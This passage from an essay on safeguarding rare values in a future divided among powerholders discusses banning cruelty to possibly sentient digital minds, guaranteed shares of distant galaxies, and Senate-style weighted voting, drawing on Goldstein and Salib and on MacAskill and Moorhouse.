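Others could pay the sadists to stop, but that would reward people for wanting to do harm. A better solution is to forbid everyone from creating victims while allowing harmless projects, however odd. This resembles the constitutional rights that Goldstein and Salib favour. But someone would have to decide who can be a victim. If most people think digital minds feel nothing, their owners will be legally free to do anything to them, and the few who disagree may be the ones with the right values. Whoever writes a limit strict enough to exclude cruelty also gains some power over which other rare views survive.

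### A place or extra votes

None of these writers proposes giving a view extra votes for being rare. John would give everyone's values equal weight, so a view with twice as many equally committed supporters should have more influence. In the diversity model, every powerholder has the same resources on average. A single bodhisattva among 10,000 people might get nearly all the distant galaxies, but only because nobody else bids for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend guaranteeing easily satisfied views at least a small share of resources, because this takes so little from other views. The nearest thing to extra votes is Goldstein and Salib's example of the United States Senate, which gives the voters of small states more weight, whatever their worldviews.

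A guaranteed share suits some rare views much better than others. A person who wants to build a new kind of society can do so in one galaxy, whatever happens in the rest. But someone who thinks preventing extreme suffering matters most gains little from a peaceful galaxy of her own if people elsewhere are causing such suffering. She needs to influence what others do with their shares, which she can do only through laws that bind everyone or by trading something they want.
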